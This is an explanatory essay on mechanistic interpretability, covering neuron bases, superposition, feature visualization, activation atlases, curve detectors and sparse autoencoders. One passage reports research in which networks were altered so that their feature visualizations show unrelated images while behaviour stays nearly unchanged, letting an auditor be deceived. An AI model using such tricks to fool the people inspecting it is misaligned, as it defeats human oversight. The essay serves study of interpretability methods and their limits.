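# How the choice of representation shapes what researchers find inside neural networks

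## What it means to represent the inside of a neural network

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training process sets the weights automatically, adjusting them little by little until the program does well on its examples. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how the trained program does what it does. Its researchers have a great advantage over neuroscientists because they can read and change every number in the network, but they struggle to write the numbers down in a form a person can follow. They have tried lists of single neurons, pictures, dictionaries of features, graphs and plain sentences. Each is a representation of the network, and the choice among them affects what researchers notice.

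### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

A neural network is made of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. Each unit of a layer, called a neuron, multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple activation function. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output is called the neuron's activation, and the layer's whole list of outputs is also called its activation. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations depend on the input.

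A layer of a thousand neurons produces a thousand numbers, which researchers can treat as the coordinates of a point in a thousand-dimensional space. The axes they use to measure that point form a basis. The obvious basis has one axis per neuron, but others are possible.

Most modern language models are transformers, a type of neural network designed for sequences. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each position in the text a vector, or list of numbers. Each layer reads from these vectors and adds to them. The vector at each position, as it is updated from layer to layer, is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the now standard account of it.

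Two kinds of component add to the stream: attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). An attention head carries information between positions. It scores how relevant each position is to the current one, multiplies each position's vector by a matrix of weights, and adds the score-weighted sum to the current position's stream. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) writes the update in a form that, for a single head, comes to xᵢ ← xᵢ + Σⱼ α(xᵢ, xⱼ) W xⱼ, where α is the attention score between positions i and j and W is the head's matrix. An MLP, which contains the transformer's neurons, uses only the current position's vector and adds its output to it. After the last layer, a matrix turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

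Researchers use "circuit" to mean a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. The glossary in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes it as a path through heads and MLPs that computes some behaviour, and notes that the specifics vary with the context. One reason is that people disagree about what should count as a part.

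### Why the numbers are not yet an explanation

We know all of the above for any network whose weights are available. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point out that we still call these systems black boxes even though we know their computation and learned parameters. We could describe a network only in its own terms, by saying that the vectors are what it encodes and that running it is its algorithm, but we would learn nothing about that particular network because the same is true of every network.

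The vision scientist David Marr made the same point with a bottle of gas in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision* (1982). Physicists describe temperature and pressure at the level of the whole gas, rather than with an equation for each particle, and then show that this description agrees in principle with the one at the level of particles.

A network's own parts are not always the right level at which to study it. Marr argued that a person who probes single elements of an ordinary computer is unlikely to learn what any of them is doing. He thought physiologists had been lucky that single brain cells seemed easier to interpret, but finding cells in the cortex that respond to hands had not enabled anyone to program a hand-detector. In artificial networks, single parts are only sometimes easy to interpret. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey,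 Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by some thirty researchers, concludes that networks do not split naturally into neurons, heads or layers.

The same review defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Anyone who has the weights can already predict the output by running the network, so understanding in this sense depends on knowing the mechanisms. Describing those mechanisms requires a vocabulary for the network's parts.

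### Two senses of the word

The field already uses "representation" in other senses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that machine-learning papers often apply the word to any pattern of activations inside a model. Philosophers use it more narrowly, for an internal component whose function is to carry information about something outside the system. Because both uses concern what goes on in the network, it is clearer to call that the network's internal encoding and to keep "representation" for the scheme researchers use to write down or draw the network. The internal encoding exists whether or not anyone studies it, and researchers can switch to a different representation without changing the network's weights.

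"Feature" is also ambiguous. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a post that brings philosophy of mind to interpretability, collects examples from two influential papers. One passage uses the word for things inside the model that weights connect, and another uses it for things in the picture, such as a cat's eyes and whiskers. The post proposes separating the vehicle (the neuron or direction that does the encoding) from the content (the thing it encodes). In the plainest usage, a feature is a property of the input that the network is supposed to track, and someone has to check whether it does.

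### Equivalent descriptions, unequal uses

Marr defined a representation as a formal system for making certain information explicit, together with a specification of how the system does so. He used numerals as an example. The Arabic numeral 37 shows the number thirty-seven as three tens and seven units, while the binary numeral 100101 shows it as the sum of 32, 4 and 1, which are powers of two. A reader can tell at a glance whether an Arabic numeral is a power of ten, but not whether it is a power of two. In binary, the reverse is true. Marr concluded that any representation makes some information explicit at the expense of other information, which goes into the background and "may be quite hard to recover".

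The choice of representation also affects which operations are easy. Addition and multiplication are easy in Arabic or binary numerals, but multiplication is hard in Roman numerals. Marr called this a key reason why Roman culture failed to develop mathematics, though his argument doesn't need such a broad historical claim. Switching between representations also takes work. Electronic circuits suit base two and people want base ten, so an engineer must either convert between them or build clumsier circuits that work in decimal.

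A few years later, Larkin and Simon (1987) made this idea more precise in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*. Two representations are informationally equivalent if a reader can infer everything in each from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, also, every inference that is quick and easy in one is quick and easy in the other. A table of x and y coordinates and a graph of the same points are informationally but not computationally equivalent, because people quickly spot a smooth curve, a peak or a break in the graph but can hardly see them in the table.

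Larkin and Simon attributed the difference partly to search. The written statement of one geometry problem had 48 elements. A program searching this list checks about 24 entries to find each element, and a typical inference rule needed about ten elements, or about 240 checks. A diagram groups those ten elements in one or two places, so 24 to 48 checks are enough. These figures count steps in a computer model, not the time people take, and they leave out the advantage Larkin and Simon thought was larger, which is how easily people recognise shapes by eye. *Informational Equivalence but Computational Differences?* (2024) traces the distinction to a dispute in 1970s psychology over whether the mind holds image-like representations, which may explain why so much of the argument concerns processing.

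For Larkin and Simon, a representation includes both the marks on the page and the operations its users can carry out on them. A chess expert sees an open file where a beginner sees empty squares. Diagrams are useless to physics students who haven't learned to draw inferences from them. A new way of drawing a neural network may likewise fail at first because nobody has learned to use it yet.

Two representations of a network can be equivalent without being equally useful. For example, one can draw a transformer as a stack of blocks, each passing its output to the next, or as a residual stream that components read from and add to. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (2025) describes the two views as mathematically equivalent. But researchers looking for circuits need the second view, because only it makes obvious that a head in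 an early layer can write information that a head many layers later can read, without anything in between having to pass it on.

Larkin and Simon held the information fixed and asked how quickly a reader could get to it. In *Thought as a Technology*, Michael Nielsen (2016) made the bolder claim that an interface can introduce new objects to think with, which users absorb until they reason in its terms. One of his examples is Harry Beck's 1933 map of the London Underground, which gave up geographical accuracy to show how stations connect. Nielsen also argued that experts often have mental pictures of their subject that they use privately but that never appear in textbooks, and that a good interface could make those pictures visible to everyone. He built two rough prototypes for problems in mechanics, one of them to work on a question he hadn't known how to answer beforehand.

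Beck's map is not informationally equivalent to the map it replaced, because no one can recover the distances from it. It became useful by throwing something away. Nielsen warned against visualisation for its own sake, and counted a mechanics textbook written around computer programs as an interface of the same kind. His evidence consists of cases and demonstrations with no measurements behind them, so the essay supports the claim that a notation can carry new ideas and says little about how often one does. (The historian Ursula Klein's term for notations that scientists manipulate on paper to produce new knowledge is "paper tools".)

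### Two features in two neurons

Suppose a layer with two neurons tracks two features of a text: whether it is in French and whether it is a question. French moves the activations along the direction (1, 1), raising both neurons by one. A question moves them along (1, −1), raising neuron 1 and lowering neuron 2. When both features are present, the two changes add.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Half the sum | Half the difference |
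|---|---|---|---|---|
| English statement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French statement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| English question | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| French question | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who studies neuron 1 alone finds that it responds equally strongly to French statements and English questions. Neuron 2 gives zero for both English statements and French questions. Both neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to inputs that appear unrelated. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that one runs along (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1), and rescale, the new coordinates are half the sum of the two activations and half their difference (neuron 1 minus neuron 2). The first coordinate is now 1 for French and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 for questions and 0 otherwise. The original and rotated coordinates are informationally equivalent, meaning that they contain the same information, but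 only the rotated ones show language and sentence type separately.

Whether the axes can be rotated like this without changing the model depends on what the network does next. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers a transformation of a word's vector that the following weights undo. The model is identical but has entirely different axes, so the original axes were not special. An activation function changes that because it acts on each neuron separately. If our two neurons passed through ReLU, the −1 in the third row would become 0, and the rotated coordinates of an English question would both be one half, making the text look half French. Elhage and colleagues call the neuron axes in such a layer a privileged basis, meaning one whose directions the architecture makes special. Features may line up with a privileged basis, but they don't have to.

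In theory, the axes of the residual stream should be arbitrary because no activation function acts on it, but in practice they are not. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attribute this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its adjustments separately for each dimension. So although the equations allow the axes to be rotated freely, a trained network may still show traces of the axes used in training.

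With two features and two neurons, some choice of axes separates the features completely. This stops working with a third feature, because a plane has room for only two directions at right angles. The third direction must overlap with the others, so whenever the third feature is active, the others will appear slightly active too. Superposition is the hypothesis that real networks do this on a large scale, storing more features than they have neurons as overlapping directions. Small artificial networks demonstrably do this under the right conditions. A polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several features, doesn't prove superposition, because two features can each be spread across the same two neurons and still lie at right angles. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two and cites a 2013 study by Szegedy and colleagues, in which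 single neurons of vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. Features spread across neurons in this way would give much the same impression without superposition.

The example is simple because its features were given. In a trained network nobody knows the features in advance, and people disagree about what a correct set of axes would be. Sharkey and colleagues write of carving a network "at its joints". Williams and colleagues object that this metaphor assumes a single natural decomposition. They point out that biology does not rely on one, since one scientist may treat an animal as a set of organs and another as a set of molecular interactions. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. That seems right, and it is close to what Sharkey and colleagues ask of an explanation, but some descriptions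 would still be wrong whatever the researcher's purpose, such as labeling neuron 1 "the French neuron".

### Four questions for any representation

We can ask four questions about any way of describing a network: what it makes explicit, what it leaves out, what new things people found with it, and how someone could disprove a claim made in its terms.

Losing information is worse than making it harder to see. The rotated axes make single neurons harder to see, but a reader can recover them with two lines of arithmetic. No one can rebuild the weights from a picture of the inputs that most activate a neuron. Most representations of large networks lose some information in this way, and Beck's map suggests that this isn't necessarily a flaw, provided users know what is missing.

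New findings are the best argument for a notation, but also the easiest one to overrate. A pattern first seen in a graph might have been just as visible in a table that nobody made. Before crediting the representation, researchers need to compare it with the older one, or at least explain why the older one would have hidden the pattern.

Researchers mostly test claims through interventions, in which they change an internal value and watch how the output changes. In an ablation, they remove a part, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. The choice of representation determines which parts they can remove. For the French question in the table, neuron 1 is at 2 and neuron 2 is at 0. Setting neuron 2 to zero changes nothing because it is already zero. Setting neuron 1 to zero removes both features, so a researcher who treats neurons as the parts may conclude that the layer handles "French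 questions" as one thing. Setting the rotated question axis to zero moves the layer to (1, 1), the point for a French statement. If the model then continues in French but stops treating the text as a question, the result supports the claim about that axis. If the language also changes, something is wrong, but researchers can't tell what from this experiment alone. According to Sharkey and colleagues, researchers can respond to such a failure by improving their account of what the parts do or by dividing the network into different parts.

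## Pictures of what a neuron responds to

One way to describe a neuron in a network that classifies photographs is to show an image that makes it respond. Much of this work concerns InceptionV1, the network that won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet challenge. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in classes such as "wok" and "great white shark", and the network's task is to name the class. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies each neuron to every patch of the image, and the neuron outputs a grid of activations, one per patch.

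Researchers can search a dataset for the photographs that activate a neuron most, or have a program build an image that does so. They call the second method feature visualization or activation maximization. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the version that most of the studies below used.

### From noise to a picture

The program starts with an image of random noise and runs the network on it. It then computes the gradient of the neuron's activation, which measures how fast the activation would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. It changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, then repeats the process with the new image. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

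The image for a first-layer neuron is easy to predict because the neuron's inputs are pixels. The gradient is therefore the neuron's weights, and the image comes to look like them. A deeper neuron depends on the pixels through many layers, so nobody could guess its image by reading its weights.

The program searches for the image

x* = argmaxₓ [a(x) − λR(x)]

where a(x) is the neuron's activation averaged over all patches, R(x) is a penalty on images that look unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) gives the objective in this general form. Researchers can replace a(x) with the activation at one patch, the squared activations of a whole layer, or the score for a class.

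Without the penalty, the program produces an image full of fine, meaningless noise to which the neuron responds strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert relate these patterns to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network give a wrong answer. Researchers have tried three main remedies: penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, requiring that the neuron still respond strongly when the image moves slightly, and training a separate model of natural images and searching only among the images it can produce. The third gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the separate model.

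The 2017 recipe relied heavily on moving the image. Before each step, the program shifted it by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to five degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. A curve or an eye still excites the neuron after these changes, but fine noise that depends on the exact position of every pixel does not.

The program also adjusted the strengths of the waves that add up to the image (the Fourier basis) instead of adjusting pixels. Pixels and waves can describe the same images, but small steps in wave strengths lead to visibly different pictures than small steps in pixel values do. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether using waves only made the search faster or also changed the final image.

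They argued that building images was worthwhile, even though photographs are easy to look up, because photographs mix what activates a neuron with things that merely accompany it. If a neuron's top photographs all show dogs on grass, researchers cannot tell from them whether it responds to the dogs or the grass. In a built image, a pattern appears either because it raised the neuron's activation or because the constraints favoured it.

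A single built image can still mislead. One neuron's image contained two eyes and some downward curves, which suggested that the neuron responded to the top of a dog's head. The researchers then built several images at once, using a "diversity term" that favoured images that differed from one another. Some of the new images had no eyes, but they shared the texture of fur. The neuron's responses to photographs broadly confirmed that it responded to this texture. One of these photographs showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

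### Activation atlases

Images of single neurons leave out how neurons work together. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, compared neurons to the letters of the alphabet, which tell a learner less about English than its common words do. Their atlas shows the combinations of activations that occur in practice. They made it in four steps:

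1. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded one layer's activations at a single random patch of each. This gave a million vectors of perhaps 512 numbers each.
2. They used UMAP, an algorithm that arranges such vectors on a flat map, to place similar vectors near each other.
3. They laid a grid over the map and averaged the vectors within each cell.
4. They drew each cell by feature visualization, with the average vector as the target.

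For the last step, they needed an image whose activation vector h points the same way as the target v. They maximised the dot product h·v multiplied by a power of the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which lowers the score of a large activation that points only roughly in the right direction. They also labelled each cell with the class its activations most support, using the gradient of the class score to estimate their contribution.

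In the atlas of a middle layer, sand and water occupy separate regions, and both support the class "sandbar". In a later layer, the two regions have merged. Other regions suggested mistakes the network might make. A cell that supported "great white shark" resembled the red stitching of a baseball. When Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's answer changed to great white shark.

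The best-known case comes from an atlas comparing frying pans with woks, in which the wok side contained something like noodles. Carter and colleagues suspected that the training photographs showed noodles in woks more often than in frying pans. They pasted noodles into the corner of frying pan photographs, and according to OpenAI, which took part in the research, this fooled the network 45% of the time. Other patches that people designed from the atlases succeeded up to 93% of the time. Across ten patches, each tried on 1,000 photographs, the network's answer changed to the intended class about 40% of the time, or about half the time when the researchers could choose the best corner and size.

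These experiments are persuasive because anyone can check them without trusting the atlas, by pasting noodles into a photograph and seeing how the network classifies it. A table of which foods appear with which pans could have revealed the same bias, but only to someone who had already thought of labelling the food. Carter and colleagues credit the atlas with revealing the patches before they knew to look for them. They acknowledge that they tested only one network and that not every comparison of two classes reveals such patches.

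An atlas shows only combinations of activations that occur in the sampled photographs, and averaging within a cell can erase a rare pattern. Cells may be neighbours because of the layout algorithm's settings, and a path that looks smooth on the map, such as one from a single piece of fruit to many, may not be smooth in the original space. Readers also cannot match a region in one layer's atlas to a region in the next, because each layer is laid out separately.

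### Reading the weights between neurons

An atlas shows what a layer responds to but not how the network computes it. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used pictures of neurons to explain the computation. Their main example was a family of curve detectors in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. *Curve Detectors*, a companion article, explains why they chose this example. Most researchers accept that networks detect edges, and curves are only a modest step beyond edges. Curves are also easy to draw artificially, which makes experiments simple.

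The previous layer contains cruder curve detectors. A five-by-five grid of weights connects each crude detector to each full one, with one weight for each relative position. If a weight is positive, activity of the crude detector at that position raises the full detector's activation, and if it is negative, activity there lowers it. Researchers can make sense of these 25 numbers once they know that both neurons respond to curves of the same orientation. The positive weights themselves form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it, so a short piece of curve running the right way at any point along the full detector's preferred curve raises its activation. When the crude detector responds to the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative.

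Researchers can read the weights in the first layer directly because the inputs are pixels. To interpret a weight in any later layer, they need to know what the neurons at both ends of the connection respond to, and the pictures were useful mainly for showing this. The same approach turned up unexpected neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth areas on the other. These neurons seem to help find the edges of objects in front of a blurred background.

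Olah and colleagues did not rest the case for curve detectors on the optimised images. They gave six further arguments:

- The photographs that activate the neurons most show curves in the expected orientation, and weaker activations go with less perfect curves.
- The neurons respond as expected to artificial curves, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
- When researchers rotate a photograph, one detector gradually falls silent and the next in the family takes over.
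- The incoming weights spell out a method for detecting curves.
- Later neurons use the detectors to build circles, spirals and other curved shapes.
- When researchers set all the weights by hand according to this account, the resulting neurons behave much like the originals.

The last argument is the strongest, since someone who had misread the weights would be unlikely to rebuild the behaviour from them. Olah and colleagues admit that they could not explain many of the smaller weights, and that a rare second kind of stimulus might also activate the neurons. Curves were also a favourable case. The claim that most neurons are understandable rests on thousands of hours of inspection by the people making the claim. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* sorts neurons into families that it describes as ad hoc and defined by humans.

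### Tests of the pictures

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how much the pictures help people predict a neuron's response. Participants saw images that activated a neuron in InceptionV1 very strongly and very weakly, and chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Ten participants were right 82% of the time with optimised images. With ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, they were right 92% of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, 23 participants were right 72% of the time with optimised images and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and neurons that earlier researchers had picked for their clear pictures were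 only slightly easier than random ones.

So the optimised images are informative, but less so than a handful of photographs. The task somewhat favours photographs, because the two new images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply, fairly, that people want explanations of how networks handle natural inputs. However, a participant who matches grass with grass can choose correctly without knowing whether the neuron responds to grass or to dogs. The experiment measures prediction on typical photographs, so it doesn't show whether optimised images are better at isolating causes. It also used photographs from the two extremes of each neuron's range, so it provides little evidence about the middle.

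In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered networks so that the units behaved almost exactly as before on photographs, but their visualizations showed something unrelated, such as the Mona Lisa. In one case, InceptionV1's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Such changes are possible because the images generated during optimisation never look like photographs, so a network can process them separately. An auditor who relied on these visualizations to inspect somebody else's network could be deceived.

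Geirhos and colleagues also compared how an unmodified InceptionV1 processes photographs and optimised images of the same class. They set the similarity between two photographs of one class at 1 and between photographs of different classes at 0. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, an optimised image scored near 0 against photographs of its own class, and the score rose only in the last third. An optimised image for "cat" thus reaches the cat output mostly through different activations from those a photograph of a cat produces. The test covered only output classes, so it doesn't show that optimised images for early neurons, such as curve detectors, fail in the same way.

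Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing a neuron's most and least activating images and their activations guarantees no better prediction of its response to other images than always guessing the midpoint of those two activations. For example, suppose one neuron's activation equals the fraction of the image that fur covers, while another's stays near zero until fur covers almost everything and then jumps to one. Both have the same most and least activating images, but for a photograph that is 60% fur, the first outputs 0.6 and the second almost zero. This is a worst-case result, so trained neurons may be more predictable, and researchers usually have other evidence too. Geirhos and colleagues sensibly advise using the pictures to form hypotheses and other evidence to confirm them.

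Real examples create a different problem, because the meaning a neuron appears to have can depend on where the examples come from. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem in a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers ranked sentences by how strongly each activated neuron 221 of the last layer. The top sentences from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking objects out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Each list on its own would have convinced a reader that the neuron had a simple meaning.

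Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, against 14% of random sets of sentences. The average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions in activation space, so neurons were no more likely than random directions to show a pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. The model places similar sentences near each other, and each dataset fills its own region of the space. The sentences in a dataset that lie furthest along any given direction are therefore likely to be close together and similar.

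The study's "neurons", however, are the 768 coordinates of the last layer's output vector. These resemble axes of the residual stream, which the architecture does not privilege. The comparison with random directions is therefore weak evidence about neurons inside an MLP. The warning about top examples applies much more widely, because it depends only on similar inputs lying close together.

### What researchers use now

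InceptionV1 is now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use both kinds of picture. They often apply them to latents, the many candidate features that a learned dictionary combines to represent a layer's activations. *SALVE* (2025) optimises images for latents and, like the 2017 recipe, randomly transforms the image at each step. It also penalises large pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels. A newer method, MACO, fixes the strength of each wave in the image and adjusts only how the waves line up, which keeps the result closer to a natural image. *VITAL* (2025) instead matches the optimised image to the distribution of real ones, and reports two user studies in which people found its pictures easier to interpret.

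Top examples remain the more common display. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found whole photographs uninformative for latents in early layers, because a latent might respond to a single patch. It therefore shows only the patches that activate the latent most. *NeuronEye* (2026) masks the rest of the photograph. For language models, researchers build dashboards, which list the passages that most activate a neuron or latent and highlight the relevant tokens. Optimisation is awkward for text because it consists of separate tokens that a program cannot change by tiny amounts. Every such dashboard can produce the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues described. The obvious precautions are to draw examples from several datasets and to include inputs that activate the latent only moderately.

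### The comparison with the microscope

*Zoom In* opens by comparing pictures of neurons to the first microscopes. Olah and colleagues recall that microscopes had little scientific influence for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published his drawings in *Micrographia*. The discovery of cells, which they describe as a qualitative result, gave biology a new kind of object to study as well as more detail about the old ones. They also recall three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. He was right that cells are the units of living things and that they are both separate entities and building blocks, but wrong that they form like crystals. Olah and colleagues likewise propose that features are the basic units of networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They had only anecdotal evidence for the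 last claim, such as curve detectors in four image networks.

Unlike a microscope, which forms an image of an object already on the slide, the program optimises an image for a neuron and so creates a picture that did not exist before in the network or its training data. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimised images for a model that predicts human brain activity. For a brain area that responds to faces, their images drove the predicted activity about four times as high as a natural photograph of a face did. They regard such images as "super-stimuli rather than canonical exemplars". Still, the images grew more complex from one visual area to the next in the order neuroscientists already knew, so exaggerated pictures can be informative.

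A constructed picture can still be evidence. Biologists stain their specimens, and in X-ray crystallography, which *Zoom In* also lists among its examples, scientists calculate a molecule's structure from the way it scatters X-rays. They can then check the calculated structure against the measured scattering. The corresponding check for an optimised image is whether it strongly activates the neuron, but meaningless noise can do that too. Researchers reject the noise because they can't read it. The readability of the pictures they keep therefore comes partly from their own choices, and they cannot treat it as a discovery about the neuron.

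*Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) penalizes bright pixels to promote dark backgrounds, so a dark background in its pictures is not evidence of what the network responds to. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns more generally that hand-designed constraints may introduce outside bias.

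The comparison works better for the weights. The 25 weights between two curve detectors are in the network whether or not anyone draws them, and a drawing adds nothing to them. But the network has no equivalent of the cell wall, which shows an observer where one unit ends and the next begins. The architecture separates neurons but doesn't separate features. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues hoped that someone would find a way to "unfold" such neurons into purer features, which would mean looking for directions in activation space that don't correspond to any single neuron.

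## Dictionaries of sparse features

Language models have many neurons like the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to websites). Rotating the axes, as in the example of French and questions, can't fully separate the features when there are more features than neurons. Researchers then need more directions than the space has dimensions, and they call such a collection a dictionary.

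As an alternative, Bricken and colleagues tried to train networks whose neurons would each respond to a single thing, by forcing most neurons to stay inactive. In the extreme case they let only one neuron be active at a time, which rules out superposition, yet the neurons remained polysemantic. Their explanation uses a hypothetical network with one neuron that is either on or off. Each text has exactly one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, and each feature is followed by a different token. The network's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token. If the neuron is on only for A, the network can give the correct token a probability of 1 when A is present and 1/3 otherwise, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the probability is always 1/2 and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss,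 so it favours the polysemantic neuron.

### More features than dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained networks small enough to show superposition directly. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

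h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i in the smaller space. The network reconstructs the feature as x′ᵢ by taking the dot product of h with that direction, adding a bias bᵢ and applying ReLU. Training minimises the squared errors (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², each weighted by the importance of its feature.

Without the ReLU, the network keeps the m most important features, gives each its own dimension and drops the rest. With the ReLU, it does the same as long as features are usually active. As they become rarer, it begins to store extra features along overlapping directions.

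For example, suppose three features in two dimensions have directions of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart, and the biases are zero. The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −½.

| Active features | Stored point h | Dot products | Read back |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
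| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is active, the ReLU removes the unwanted negative values and the network recovers the feature exactly. When two are active, each lowers the other's reading by half, which is called interference. When all three are active, they cancel completely.

Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is active independently in 5% of inputs, exactly one is active 19 times as often as exactly two. At 50%, the two cases are equally common, and the errors do much more harm.

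The ReLU also affects which directions work well. Elhage and colleagues point out that negative overlaps cause no error when a single feature is active, so the network tends to learn directions more than a right angle apart. When it stored five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, in two dimensions, their directions formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are only 72 degrees apart, so one active feature slightly raises its neighbours' readings. The network learned a small negative bias that cancels this increase.

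In a larger network with 30 dimensions and 400 possible features, they measured how much of a dimension each feature had to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The sum includes the feature itself, so for the triangle it is 1 + ¼ + ¼, and each feature gets two thirds of a dimension. The measured values clustered at a few fractions: ¾ for features arranged as a tetrahedron, ⅔ for triangles, ½ for pairs pointing in opposite directions and ⅖ for pentagons. These resemble the solutions of the Thomson problem, which asks how charges that repel each other arrange themselves on a sphere. The arrangement can also change abruptly. When the researchers made one feature of a pentagon rare enough, the network dropped it and rearranged the other four into two opposite pairs.

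Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was partly specific to their model. The neatest shapes appeared when all features were equally common, equally important and independent, which is surely untrue of features in language. So the experiments do not show how much superposition a real language model contains.

### The sparse autoencoder

Recovering overlapping features from activations is hard even for someone who knows their directions. The three directions of the triangle sum to zero, so raising all three features by the same amount leaves h unchanged. The feature values (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) therefore produce the same h. A researcher who assumes that few features are active would choose (1, 1, 0).

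A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, builds this assumption into its training. It is a small network that learns a dictionary by rebuilding another network's activations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use a version with an encoder, a decoder and a two-part loss, which for an activation vector a come to:

fᵢ(a) = ReLU(eᵢ · a + cᵢ)

â = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(a) dᵢ

Loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(a) ‖dᵢ‖

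The encoder computes an activation fᵢ for each latent, or dictionary entry, from a learned direction eᵢ and bias cᵢ. The decoder multiplies each latent's decoder direction dᵢ by its activation, sums the results, and adds a bias b. Training adjusts the directions and biases to lower the average loss over many activation vectors.

The first term of the loss penalizes the reconstruction error, a − â. The second term, an L1 penalty, keeps the total activation small, so most latents are zero for any one input. This term multiplies each activation by the length of dᵢ because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Neither term measures whether a person can understand a latent or whether the latent affects the network's output, so researchers can use these two properties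 as independent tests.

Bricken and colleagues chose this method partly because it is limited in what it can compute. An ideal algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot use from the activations, whereas an SAE's encoder does much the same kind of computation as an MLP. This limit makes the encoder less accurate. In the triangle, no single weighted sum followed by a ReLU can return the right value for a feature in every case where one or two features are active.

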